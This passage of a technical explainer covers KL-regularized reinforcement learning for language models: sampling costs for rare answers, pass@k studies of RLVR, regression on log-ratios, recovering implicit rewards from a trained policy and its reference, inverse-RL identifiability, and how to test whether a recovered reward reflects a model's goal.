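### Small gaps and distant policies

If the reward enforces π_T, the maximum of J is J(π_T), and the identity behind the tilted policy becomes

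J(π_T) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π_T)

A run's final divergence from its target is its shortfall from the maximum of J, divided by β. A shortfall of 0.001 therefore means a divergence of 0.01 nats at β = 0.1 but 1 nat at β = 0.001. In the running example, the untrained reference is 1.21 nats from the target. At β = 0.001, where the enforcing rewards are a hundred times smaller than at β = 0.1, the reference is already within about 0.0012 of the maximum.

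Pinsker's inequality turns this into a guarantee about probabilities, because it bounds the total variation distance between two policies by the square root of half their divergence. A shortfall of at most 0.005β therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.05. That limit on the shortfall is 0.0005 at β = 0.1 and 0.000005 at β = 0.001.

KL(π‖π_T) is also small when a policy leaves out answers that the target gives. The policy (0.4, 0.6, 0) never gives C, which the target gives half the time, yet its divergence is only 0.69 nats and its shortfall at β = 0.1 is 0.069. With a pass/fail reward and a weak penalty, the shortfall almost disappears. If B and C pass and β is 0.001, the optimum gives B 90% of the time and C 10%. "Always B" falls short by 0.0001 and "always C" by 0.0023, because all three policies practically always pass and only the penalty distinguishes them.

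### The cost of finding a rare answer

Suppose the reference policy gives C with probability one in a billion, and every other answer gets zero reward. At β = 0.1, a reward of about 2.07 for C raises its probability to one half in the optimal policy. But the reward has no direct effect until C is sampled during training, which takes about a billion attempts on average. Making C ten times rarer adds only 0.23 to the required reward but multiplies the average number of attempts by ten.

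*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why GRPO has particular difficulty with correct answers that the model rarely produces. If every answer in a group fails, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero for each of them, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. When the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Any KL penalty still acts on these groups, but it only pulls the policy back towards the reference.

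Feedback on partial answers can greatly reduce the sampling needed to reach a target policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* compares two ways of sampling from a tilted policy. The paper shows that drawing whole answers and rejecting the unsuitable ones takes time proportional to the largest ratio of target to reference probability for a whole answer. If the sampler instead chooses one token at a time, using exact values for partial answers, the time depends on the largest ratio for a single token. For example, a target answer of thirty tokens, each with probability one half under the reference policy, has a probability of about one in a billion. Sampling it token by token takes on the order of 60 token draws instead of a billion whole answers, because the ratio for each token is at most 2. However, computing the exact values is usually intractable.

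### A lower bound on sampling

Foster and colleagues separately count how many responses the algorithm generates and how many of those it needs scored. They relate both counts to the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all responses, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's. The coefficient is 50 for the target in the running example and 500 million for the one-in-a-billion answer.

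Their results concern the linear policy class described earlier, with d features, and assume that the optimum belongs to it. Features and rewards are bounded, and the algorithm discovers a response's features only by generating it. For rewards with a range of 1, they prove that an algorithm that works on all such problems must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate at least on the order of

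min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), coverage coefficient}

responses. At β = 0.01 with a million features, the first two terms are both about 5 × 10²¹, so coverage usually sets the limit. The proof hides a single high-reward response. The algorithm can search through a number of policies that grows exponentially with d, or it can sample the reference until the response turns up.

Ordinary online DPO pays for poor coverage in scored responses as well. Xie and co-authors' XPO avoids this by adding a bonus for exploration, but nobody knows whether its update can run in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in two phases:

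1. It draws pairs of responses from the reference and asks for scores only when the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover.
2. It fits a reward to the scores, samples from the reference tilted by that reward, asks for more scores and refits. Where the features are still uncertain, it ignores the fitted reward.

The number of scored responses grows with d² and does not depend on coverage. The number of generated responses grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound does.

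SpannerSampling outputs a sampling procedure, not a network with new weights. Each new answer requires a number of draws from the reference policy roughly equal to the coverage coefficient, which is practical when the coefficient is 50 but not when it is 500 million. Foster and colleagues also show that no method can run in polynomial time if it needs few scores and explores only with policies from the model class. If the optimum has an explicit token-by-token form within that class, exploring at each token replaces the whole-response coefficient with a smaller token-level one.

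The lower bound describes the worst case, in which the model can find the hidden response only by luck or exhaustive search. Real problems often share steps with easier ones, so training on the easier problems can make a rare answer more likely before the model has ever produced it. How far training gets is therefore partly an empirical question.

### Whether trained models solve new problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models tested in mathematics included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

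The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Models trained with two other recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, led their base models by up to nearly 30% at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew.

Lucky guesses do not seem to account for this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 23. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

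Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%.

With a pass/fail reward, reaching the exact optimum of J cannot lower pass@k on a training prompt for any k, because tilting never lowers the probability of a passing answer. A fall on training problems therefore shows that the run missed the optimum. Yue and colleagues measured a fall on test problems, which could also come from how the network generalises.

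They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. Since a softmax gives every permitted text some probability, this conclusion can only apply to a practical number of attempts. They acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which sharpens and truncates both models' distributions, so pass@k depends on the sampler as well as the policy.

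*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and attributes the fall in pass@k to problems that the base model solves unreliably but would solve in repeated attempts. On these problems, the model commits to one approach too early in training and loses others that would have worked. Problems the base model rarely or never solves contribute little, because there are few successes to lose.

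Other researchers argue that training does create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that a model improves at sub-tasks it can already solve, then combines them into solutions that the base model did not produce. This is plausible because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. Both sides can be right about such a case, because the solution was in the reference's support before training but was too unlikely to appear in an ordinary test.

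Longer training may also help. Cai and colleagues cite work in which long, carefully controlled runs extended the range of problems that a model could solve. Their own method has three rounds. In each round, they take up to 256 samples per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continue with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

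Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training on verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain shows that a small amount of supervised training can enable a model to produce new answers, which reinforcement learning can then build on. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the base model, because the teacher's solutions changed the starting policy.

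These studies do not settle whether a KL penalty helps or hurts at large k. Yue and colleagues describe the penalty as optional in the algorithms. The ProRL models that Wu and colleagues examined were trained with one.

### Runs that stop improving

Training often reaches a plateau well before the optimum. A common explanation is that the policy has lost entropy, a measure of its randomness, and no longer explores. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on Qwen3-8B. Two runs trained for 500 steps with an entropy bonus, added to the loss in one and to the reward in the other, and then for 500 more steps without it. Entropy rose while the bonus lasted, but neither run ended on a higher plateau than ordinary GRPO.

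They then varied sharpness, their term for the reward gap between right and wrong answers divided by β, comparing values of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy stopped rising earlier at higher sharpness, but at 200 the model learned slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

As with PrAg-PO's penalty test, the optimum cannot explain these differences. Even a sharpness of 200 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 10⁸⁷ at the optimum, so the settings must have changed the course of training.

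Jia and colleagues' remedy, reward budgeting, divides a fixed total reward among the correct answers in each group. If one of eight answers is correct, it receives the whole reward, and if seven are correct, each receives a seventh. At β = 0.001, the sharpness falls from 1,000 with one correct answer to 143 with seven. With GRPO's standardisation, it is 3,024 for either number, so GRPO pushes as hard on a nearly mastered problem as on one the model is just beginning to solve.

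They also ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B with and without the KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| KL penalty | Ordinary rewards | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 59.87% | 66.53% |
| No | 60.27% | 65.65% |

Removing the penalty made little difference, while budgeting added 5 to 7 points. Some benchmarks are small. The 10-point gain on AIME24 in the run with the penalty, for example, is three of its 30 problems. Entropy generally fell with budgeting, which is further evidence that a run can keep improving without high entropy.

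### References that are too narrow

A reference can have full support and still make training unstable. Suppose a robot's reference policy chooses a torque from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the target has the same standard deviation but a mean that is 0.5 higher. The KL divergence is 0.5²/(2σ²), which is 12.5 nats for σ = 0.1 and 1,250 nats for σ = 0.01. The penalty's gradient with respect to the mean also grows a hundredfold. Some reward enforces the target in either case, but the narrower reference requires much larger reward differences and produces much larger updates.

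Rudner and co-authors pointed out this problem in 2021 for references fitted to expert demonstrations. The variance of such a reference can collapse away from the data, which makes the penalty most severe in situations the demonstrations did not cover, where the reference has the least evidence behind it.

### Fitting the log-ratio directly

At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every answer to a prompt. An algorithm can aim at this condition itself. Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) treats it as a regression problem and minimises the squared error in

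β log [π(y)/μ(y)] = r(y) − c

Here μ is the sampler, the earlier copy of the policy that generated the data, and c is a constant for each prompt. When c is chosen to minimise the loss, the loss is proportional to the variance of r − β log(π/μ) over the sampler's answers. In the running example, with the reference policy as the sampler, this variance is 0.0086 before training and zero at the target.

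The regression's main advantage is with old data. Computing the gradient of J from another policy μ's samples requires weighting each answer by π/μ. If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under π than under μ, that weight is about 21,000. Developers usually clip such weights, which biases the update. The regression uses only the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 10 in this example.

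Zhang proves that zero loss identifies the tilted policy, assuming that there are finitely many tokens, responses have a maximum length, rewards are bounded, and the policy and the sampler both give every permitted response positive probability. The network must also be able to represent the tilted policy. If it cannot, the regression and J can select different policies from among those it can represent.

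KLPO tilts the sampler μ, so its target changes whenever the sampler does. Data from several samplers pull the policy towards several targets at once. A developer who wants the target for a fixed reference can replace μ with π_ref in the equation. Under Zhang's regression theorem, the data can still come from any distribution that covers the support.

Training on whole responses requires either several responses per prompt or a separate estimate of the constant c, because some value of c fits a single response perfectly under any policy. The token-level version needs only one response per prompt, but it has the different target described earlier, in which each token's effect on the ordinary average determines the tilt.

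Regression still requires coverage. If the data in the example contain only A and B, every policy that assigns them probabilities in the ratio two to three fits perfectly, whatever probability it assigns to C. A hundred samples from the reference contain no C about 37% of the time. Zhang's results are mathematical, and he lists large-scale experiments and convergence analysis as next steps.

### Checks on a trained policy

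The earlier test of a candidate reward also works on a finished run, with the trained policy in place of the target. The reward minus β times the log-ratio should be the same for every answer to a prompt. The weaker the penalty, the more closely these values must agree. If the values for two answers differ by 0.05, their relative probability is off by a factor of about 1.65 at β = 0.1, but by a factor of exp(50) at β = 0.001. The earlier exception for tools with random outputs also applies.

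The test should include answers that did not come from the trained policy. The policy (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives −0.069 for both A and B, so its own samples pass perfectly even though it no longer produces C. Samples from the reference and good answers from other sources can reveal that C is missing.

When the developer can calculate the target's probabilities, the test also measures how far the trained policy is from the target. If the reward is β log(π_T/π_ref), the test's average result over samples from the trained policy is −β KL(π‖π_T). Dividing by −β gives the divergence, even when the model has too many possible answers to list.

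A small problem with a known target is a good way to find errors in the training code itself. The developer runs the code on the three-answer example with the log-ratio reward and compares the outcome with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The table shows three possible results at β = 0.1:

| Final policy | Possible cause | KL(π‖π_T) | KL(π_T‖π) | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | No learning | 1.21 | 2.02 | 0.121 |
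| (0.166, 0.033, 0.801) | GRPO's uncorrected penalty | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.027 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | C never sampled | 0.69 | Infinite | 0.069 |

Both KL(π‖π_T) and KL(π_T‖π) are worth computing, since only the second becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the target includes. Repeating the run with several random seeds shows whether the outcome depends on the seed.

For reasoning tasks, where the target is usually just a high pass rate, the developer can compare pass@k before and after training, using the same sampling settings and values of k up to at least 128. The comparison is most informative when it separates training problems from test problems and groups both by the original model's pass rate. An average over all problems can hide a loss on problems the original model solved only occasionally.

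## Recovering a reward from a trained policy and its reference

The checks on a finished run need the reward that the developer trained with. A researcher may instead have only the trained model and its reference, and want to work out the reward. At the optimum, the reward is β times the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, so the two models' probabilities are enough:

1. Choose a prompt and some answers to it. The answers can come from either model or from a person.
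2. Run each answer's text through both models and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, with the masks, temperature and length limit that training used.
3. Subtract the reference's total from the trained model's and multiply by β. The result is the answer's implicit reward.
4. Compare the implicit rewards of answers to the same prompt.

If the trained policy in the running example is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β is 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.150, 0.120 and 0.391. The researcher concludes that B received 0.271 more reward than A in training, and C received 0.271 more than B.

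### What can go wrong

This conclusion is right only if the researcher knows the reference and β, both policies give positive probability to all three answers, and training used the ordinary KL penalty and came close to the optimum. The table shows what the procedure returns when one of these conditions fails. The true gaps are 0.271 throughout.

| What went wrong | Trained policy | Recovered gap, B over A | Recovered gap, C over B |
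|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Researcher assumes a uniform reference | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| Researcher assumes β = 0.2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Training stopped halfway | (0.644, 0.249, 0.107) | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| GRPO's uncorrected penalty | (0.166, 0.033, 0.801) | 0.069 | 0.538 |
| Training never sampled C | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.271 | −∞ |

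The published base model is often not the reference, so it is easy to use the wrong one. If the developer first fine-tuned the base model on example answers, comparing the trained policy with the base model mixes the effect of that fine-tuning into the recovered reward. If training replaced the reference several times, comparing the trained policy with the first reference gives the sum of the rewards from all rounds, and comparing it with the last gives only the final round's reward.

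If β is unknown, the researcher can still recover the order of the answers by reward and the ratio of the gaps between them, here one to one, but not the size of the gaps. Knowing one gap is enough to calculate β and the other gaps. For example, if C earned 0.542 more than A, β is 0.542 divided by the difference in their log-ratios, 5.416, which is 0.1.

"Halfway" in the table means that the gaps between log-ratios have grown to half the size they reach at the optimum. A finished run with the same reward at β = 0.2 produces the same policy, so the two models alone are not enough to tell the halfway run from the finished one.

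GRPO's uncorrected penalty needs a different formula because its optimum satisfies r = λ − βπ_ref/π. Applying this formula to the fifth row again gives gaps of 0.271. Without a KL penalty, no formula applies. The log-ratio then measures how far training had moved each answer's probability when it stopped, which depends on the number of steps and on the samples. Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty.

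In the last row, the best answer, C, looks like the worst because training never found it. With a softmax, C's probability would be tiny instead of zero and its implicit reward strongly negative instead of negative infinity, but C would still wrongly look like the worst answer. If an answer has zero probability under both policies, its implicit reward is undefined.

### Comparing prompts

Even when every condition holds, implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable, because an answer's implicit reward depends on how much better it is than the alternatives to the same prompt. Suppose two prompts each have two answers, which the reference gives equally often. The true rewards are 0.9 and 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.2 and 0 on the second. At β = 0.1, the better answer's implicit reward is 0.038 on the first prompt and 0.057 on the second, so the answer with a true reward of 0.2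 has a higher implicit reward than the one with a true reward of 0.9.

For the same reason, a negative implicit reward does not mean that an answer is bad. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) points out that the average implicit reward over the reference's own answers is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. The paper uses this to explain why the implicit reward of preferred answers can fall during DPO, although DPO is meant to favour them. Developers often create the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and the average implicit reward of those answers then has to fall. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both fell while the gap between them widened.

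### What a second environment adds

For a system that acts over many steps, one policy determines the reward only up to one free number per state, the value v(s). Take the earlier two-room robot, with β = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, which ends 90% of its steps in room 2 whichever room the step starts in. At least two rewards explain this behaviour:

- A place reward pays 0.244 for each step that begins in room 2.
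- An action reward pays 0.220 more for switching than for staying in room 1, and 0.220 more for staying than for switching in room 2.

If the discount factor were 0.5, the two rewards would lead to different policies. The robot would still end 90% of its steps in room 2 under the action reward, but only 77% under the place reward, because the benefit of the place reward arrives one step later and so would count for less.

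Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy of this kind can remove the freedom. Suppose two agents have the same reward, reference and β, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Writing the many-step formula once for each agent and subtracting gives, for every state and action,

β log [π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] − v₁(s) + v₂(s)

The reward and the reference have cancelled. The left side is known, and the unknowns are the two agents' values. If the equations determine v₁ up to a constant, the many-step formula gives the reward up to a constant.

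In the example, suppose the researcher also observes a second robot, with a discount factor of 0.5, that ends 77% of its steps in room 2. The log-odds of ending in room 2 are 2.197 for the first robot and 1.221 for the second. Multiplying the difference by β gives 0.0977, and dividing that by 0.4, the difference between the discount factors, gives 0.244 as the extra value of room 2. Discounted by 0.9, this value accounts for all of the first robot's preference for room 2, so the place reward is right. If the second robot had also ended 90% of its steps there, the extra value would have been zero and the action reward would have been right.

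The calculation also shows how the method can fail in practice. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the log-odds changes the answer by 0.0025 here, but would change it by 0.1 if the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the equations magnify small errors in the estimated policies when the two environments are nearly alike.

Cao and colleagues' condition for the equations to have essentially one solution is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test on a matrix. The matrix has one row for each pair of a state and an action, and its columns hold the coefficients of the 2n unknown values, where n is the number of states. The data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank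 cannot be 2n, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. For the two rooms, the rank is 3, which meets this condition.

If only the discount factor differs, a smaller matrix is enough. It stacks the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others. This matrix must have rank n − 1, so the choice of action must affect the next state in enough different ways. If all of a robot's actions led to the same place, the condition would fail for any pair of discount factors. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in estimated transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for when these probabilities are estimated. They also extend the test to rewards built from known features, which are easier to identify when there are fewer features.

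Researchers cannot recover some parts of a reward, however many agents they observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one whose changes depend only on its own past. If a robot's reward includes a bonus for rainy days, the bonus does not affect what the robot does, because the robot cannot change the weather. Prompts in single-turn training are also exogenous, because the model has no influence on which prompt comes next. Researchers therefore cannot learn how rewards on different prompts compare from any collection of models trained on the same reward.

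The method also needs a second policy that is optimal for the same reward under the changed conditions, which someone with a single finished model does not have.

### Estimating the reward from behaviour

A researcher who has a language model's weights can compute the probabilities directly. For a robot, a person or a model that returns only text, the researcher has to estimate them from observed behaviour, and the estimation error carries over to the reward. Two recent papers bound this error for an entropy bonus of known strength β, rather than a KL penalty.

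Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. The researcher sees n independent runs by an expert on a task with a fixed number of steps, and can solve for the optimal policy under any weights. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n once n is large enough. If the environment is deterministic and some weights reproduce the expert exactly, the KL divergence between the expert's runs and the recovered policy's is of order d/n. With 10 features and 1,000 runs, that is about 0.01 nats, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier results for this type of method showed the recovered policy's imitation error shrinking at the slower rate of 1/√n.

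Their result holds even if the expert does not visit every state, and if no weights reproduce the expert, it bounds the distance to the best available weights. It does require every change in the weights to alter the optimal behaviour, since otherwise the data could not determine them. Weights that hardly affect behaviour count for little in the error measure, so their estimates can still be far off. In the deterministic case, a lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors, but with random transitions the upper and lower bounds may differ.

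Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, recover a reward without assuming features. They fit a policy to one long record of N steps of the expert's behaviour. From all the rewards compatible with that policy, they then choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. If the expert's policy belongs to a class with finitely many parameters, the squared error of this reward is of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Their bounds assume that there are finitely many actions, that each has at least some minimum probability, and that the influence of the starting state fades quickly. A known reference policy cancels out of the error, so the upper bounds also hold with a KL penalty.

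If the researcher knows only that the policies vary smoothly with a d-dimensional state, the squared error falls like N^(−2b/(2b+d)), where b measures the smoothness. A lower bound has the same exponent. With b = 2, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data for a two-dimensional state and about 4,000 times as much for a 20-dimensional one. These rates also assume that the researcher knows the transition probabilities, and estimating them adds further errors.

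More data brings the estimate closer to the smallest compatible reward, which need not be the one that produced the behaviour. For the robot that ends 90% of its steps in room 2, the smallest reward gives about 0.121 for choosing the action that leads to room 2 and about 0.109 for starting there. If the true reward is the place reward, a researcher with unlimited data would still recover this mixture. Using it, they would predict that a robot with a discount factor of 0.5 would end 85% of its steps in room 2, but the correct figure is 77%.

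### Implicit rewards as reward models

Since a policy and its reference together score any answer, a developer can use them in place of a separate reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this implicit reward model with an explicit one. They started both from the same language model and trained them on the same answer pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model computed its reward with a linear head on the network's internal representation of the answer, and the implicit one used β times the log-ratio. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the model ranked the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%.

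The table gives averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a set of ranked chat answers, and RewardMATH is a set of solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
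| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worst when the content was familiar but the wording was new. A smaller experiment isolated this effect by training models to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models preferred the agreeing answer in only about 2% of pairs.

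Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward changes in training. If the network's representations stay fixed, a training step raises the explicit reward of any answer whose representation resembles the preferred answer's, whatever its words. The effect on the implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers share, and a step can lower the reward of a paraphrase. This is clearest when each answer is a single token, because each step then changes only the output weights of the two tokens in the training pair. The gap in log-ratio between two tokens that never appear in training stays at zero, so the implicit model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can rank them if their representations are informative. The main experiments let the representations change, and the results still fitted this account.

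They also rule out the explanation that an implicit model must learn to produce right answers as well as recognise them, because raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability. A model can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ without multiplying the total probability of right answers by more than exp(δ/β). For δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 that factor is 148, so a right answer that started with a probability of one in a trillion would still almost never be sampled. In a test on finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, against 98.0% for explicit ones, but never generated a correct route.

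No one has yet explained why implicit models have an advantage on mathematics and code after chat training. The researchers knew the reference and β exactly in all these tests, so faulty reconstruction did not cause the poor rankings. The log-ratio was the exact reward for which each policy was optimal, but that reward did not generalise as the preferences did.

Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the most likely continuation under a DPO-trained model is equivalent to searching for the one with the highest reward, when the reward includes the KL penalty and the value of what follows. On 256 test posts, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit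 reward.

Implicit rewards can also score each step of a solution by summing the log-ratios of that step's tokens. In principle, these scores could help a developer find where a proof goes wrong. The altered job-offer summary is only weak evidence that step scores are accurate, and Razin and colleagues tested only complete answers.

### Rewards from models that never had one

The procedure does not require that anyone trained the model by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues observe that any language model's token scores are the optimal Q-values for some reward, and warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. With an entropy bonus of strength 1 in place of a KL penalty, the reward for a token is its score minus the value of the text that follows. Over a whole answer the values cancel except the first, and the total is

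log π(y|x) + a constant for the prompt

The reward extracted from a model that has only learned to predict text is the log-probability the model assigns to the text, so it ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them.

The same idea lets developers transfer a reward between models. In proxy tuning, they multiply a large model's probability for each token by a power of the ratio of that token's probabilities under a small tuned model and its untuned version. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as tilting the large model by the small model's implicit rewards. The transfer is approximate because each token's log-ratio includes values that depend on how the small reference continues the text.

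In the earlier two-token example, the log-ratios raise the chance of starting with a from 50% to 80%, mainly because aa has the highest reward. Suppose a new reference also starts with a half the time but follows it with a second a only 10% of the time instead of 50%. The optimum for whole answers then has a 59% chance of starting with a, whereas tilting the first token by its old ratio still gives 80%.

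### From a reward to a goal

Recovering a reward from a model's policy does not by itself show that the model pursues that reward, because every policy with the same support as its reference is optimal for some reward. With n answers there are n − 1 independent reward gaps and n − 1 independent probabilities, so the fit is always exact. A random number generator that draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has the same implicit reward as the trained model, and so does a model that learned these frequencies from example answers. The fit also does not show that training used this reward, since the model that learned from examples received no reward.

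The reply to this objection is that a reward can be simple and predict behaviour the researcher did not use to construct it. A reward of 0.271 per unit of length reproduces the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with one number instead of two. With three answers, this could be a coincidence. If five features reproduced the log-ratios of 10,000 answers, chance would be a poor explanation, because the log-ratios of an arbitrary policy follow no such pattern. Training on examples could still produce the pattern, since a model that imitated long answers would also have log-ratios that rise with length. A simple reward therefore also has to make successful predictions.

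The predictions can concern either a new training run or the finished model in a new situation, and these support different conclusions.

To test the recovered reward, someone with access to the original reward trains again from a different reference or at a different β, and the researcher predicts the outcome from the recovered reward. Suppose the first run stopped halfway, at (0.644, 0.249, 0.107), and the researcher took it for a finished run at β = 0.1. The recovered reward gaps of 0.135 predict (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at β = 0.05, but a finished run with the true reward would give (0.002, 0.038, 0.960), so the test would reveal the mistake. Successful predictions are good evidence that the recovered reward matches the one used in training. They are little evidence of what the finished model pursues, because the original reward shapes the new run directly.

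Lowering the trained model's sampling temperature is not equivalent to training at a lower β, because it sharpens the reference distribution as well as the reward's effect. Halving the temperature squares the policy's probabilities and renormalises them, which gives about (0.11, 0.24, 0.66).

Identifying a model's goal requires testing the finished model in a changed environment. Suppose the robot chooses between two levers, one for staying and one for switching, and an engineer swaps their effects. If the robot pursues the place reward, it should change levers and still end 90% of its steps in room 2. If it pursues the action reward, which pays for particular levers, it should keep using the same levers and end 90% of its steps in room 1.

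The free values v(s) matter most here. If a researcher sets them all to zero, the reward for each action is β times its log-ratio, and the original policy is optimal for that reward whatever the discount factor and transition probabilities. A researcher who uses this per-action implicit reward will therefore always predict that the system will keep acting as before. To attribute a goal to the system, the researcher has to choose other values, such as ones that make the reward depend only on the robot's location, and then test that choice.

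For such a test, the researcher has to fix the reward, β and the values before seeing the new behaviour, since refitting them would again allow a perfect fit. The environment has to change in a way that makes the proposed goal and a fixed habit lead to different behaviour. The system must be able to tell that the environment has changed, or its failure to adapt shows only that it did not know. The change must also be absent from training, because a robot trained with both arrangements of the levers could have learned a separate habit for each.

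The researcher does not always need to identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if other rewards also fit both experts. For instance, an unknown bonus for rain does not change a robot's optimal behaviour if the robot cannot affect the weather.

The experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers shows how a plausible goal can fail to predict implicit rewards. A researcher who looked only at the eight original answers would find higher implicit rewards for agreement in every pair, and might conclude that the model favours agreeing with people. Paraphrasing the answers keeps their meaning, so the same goal predicts the same ranking, but the implicit reward models reversed it about 98% of the time.
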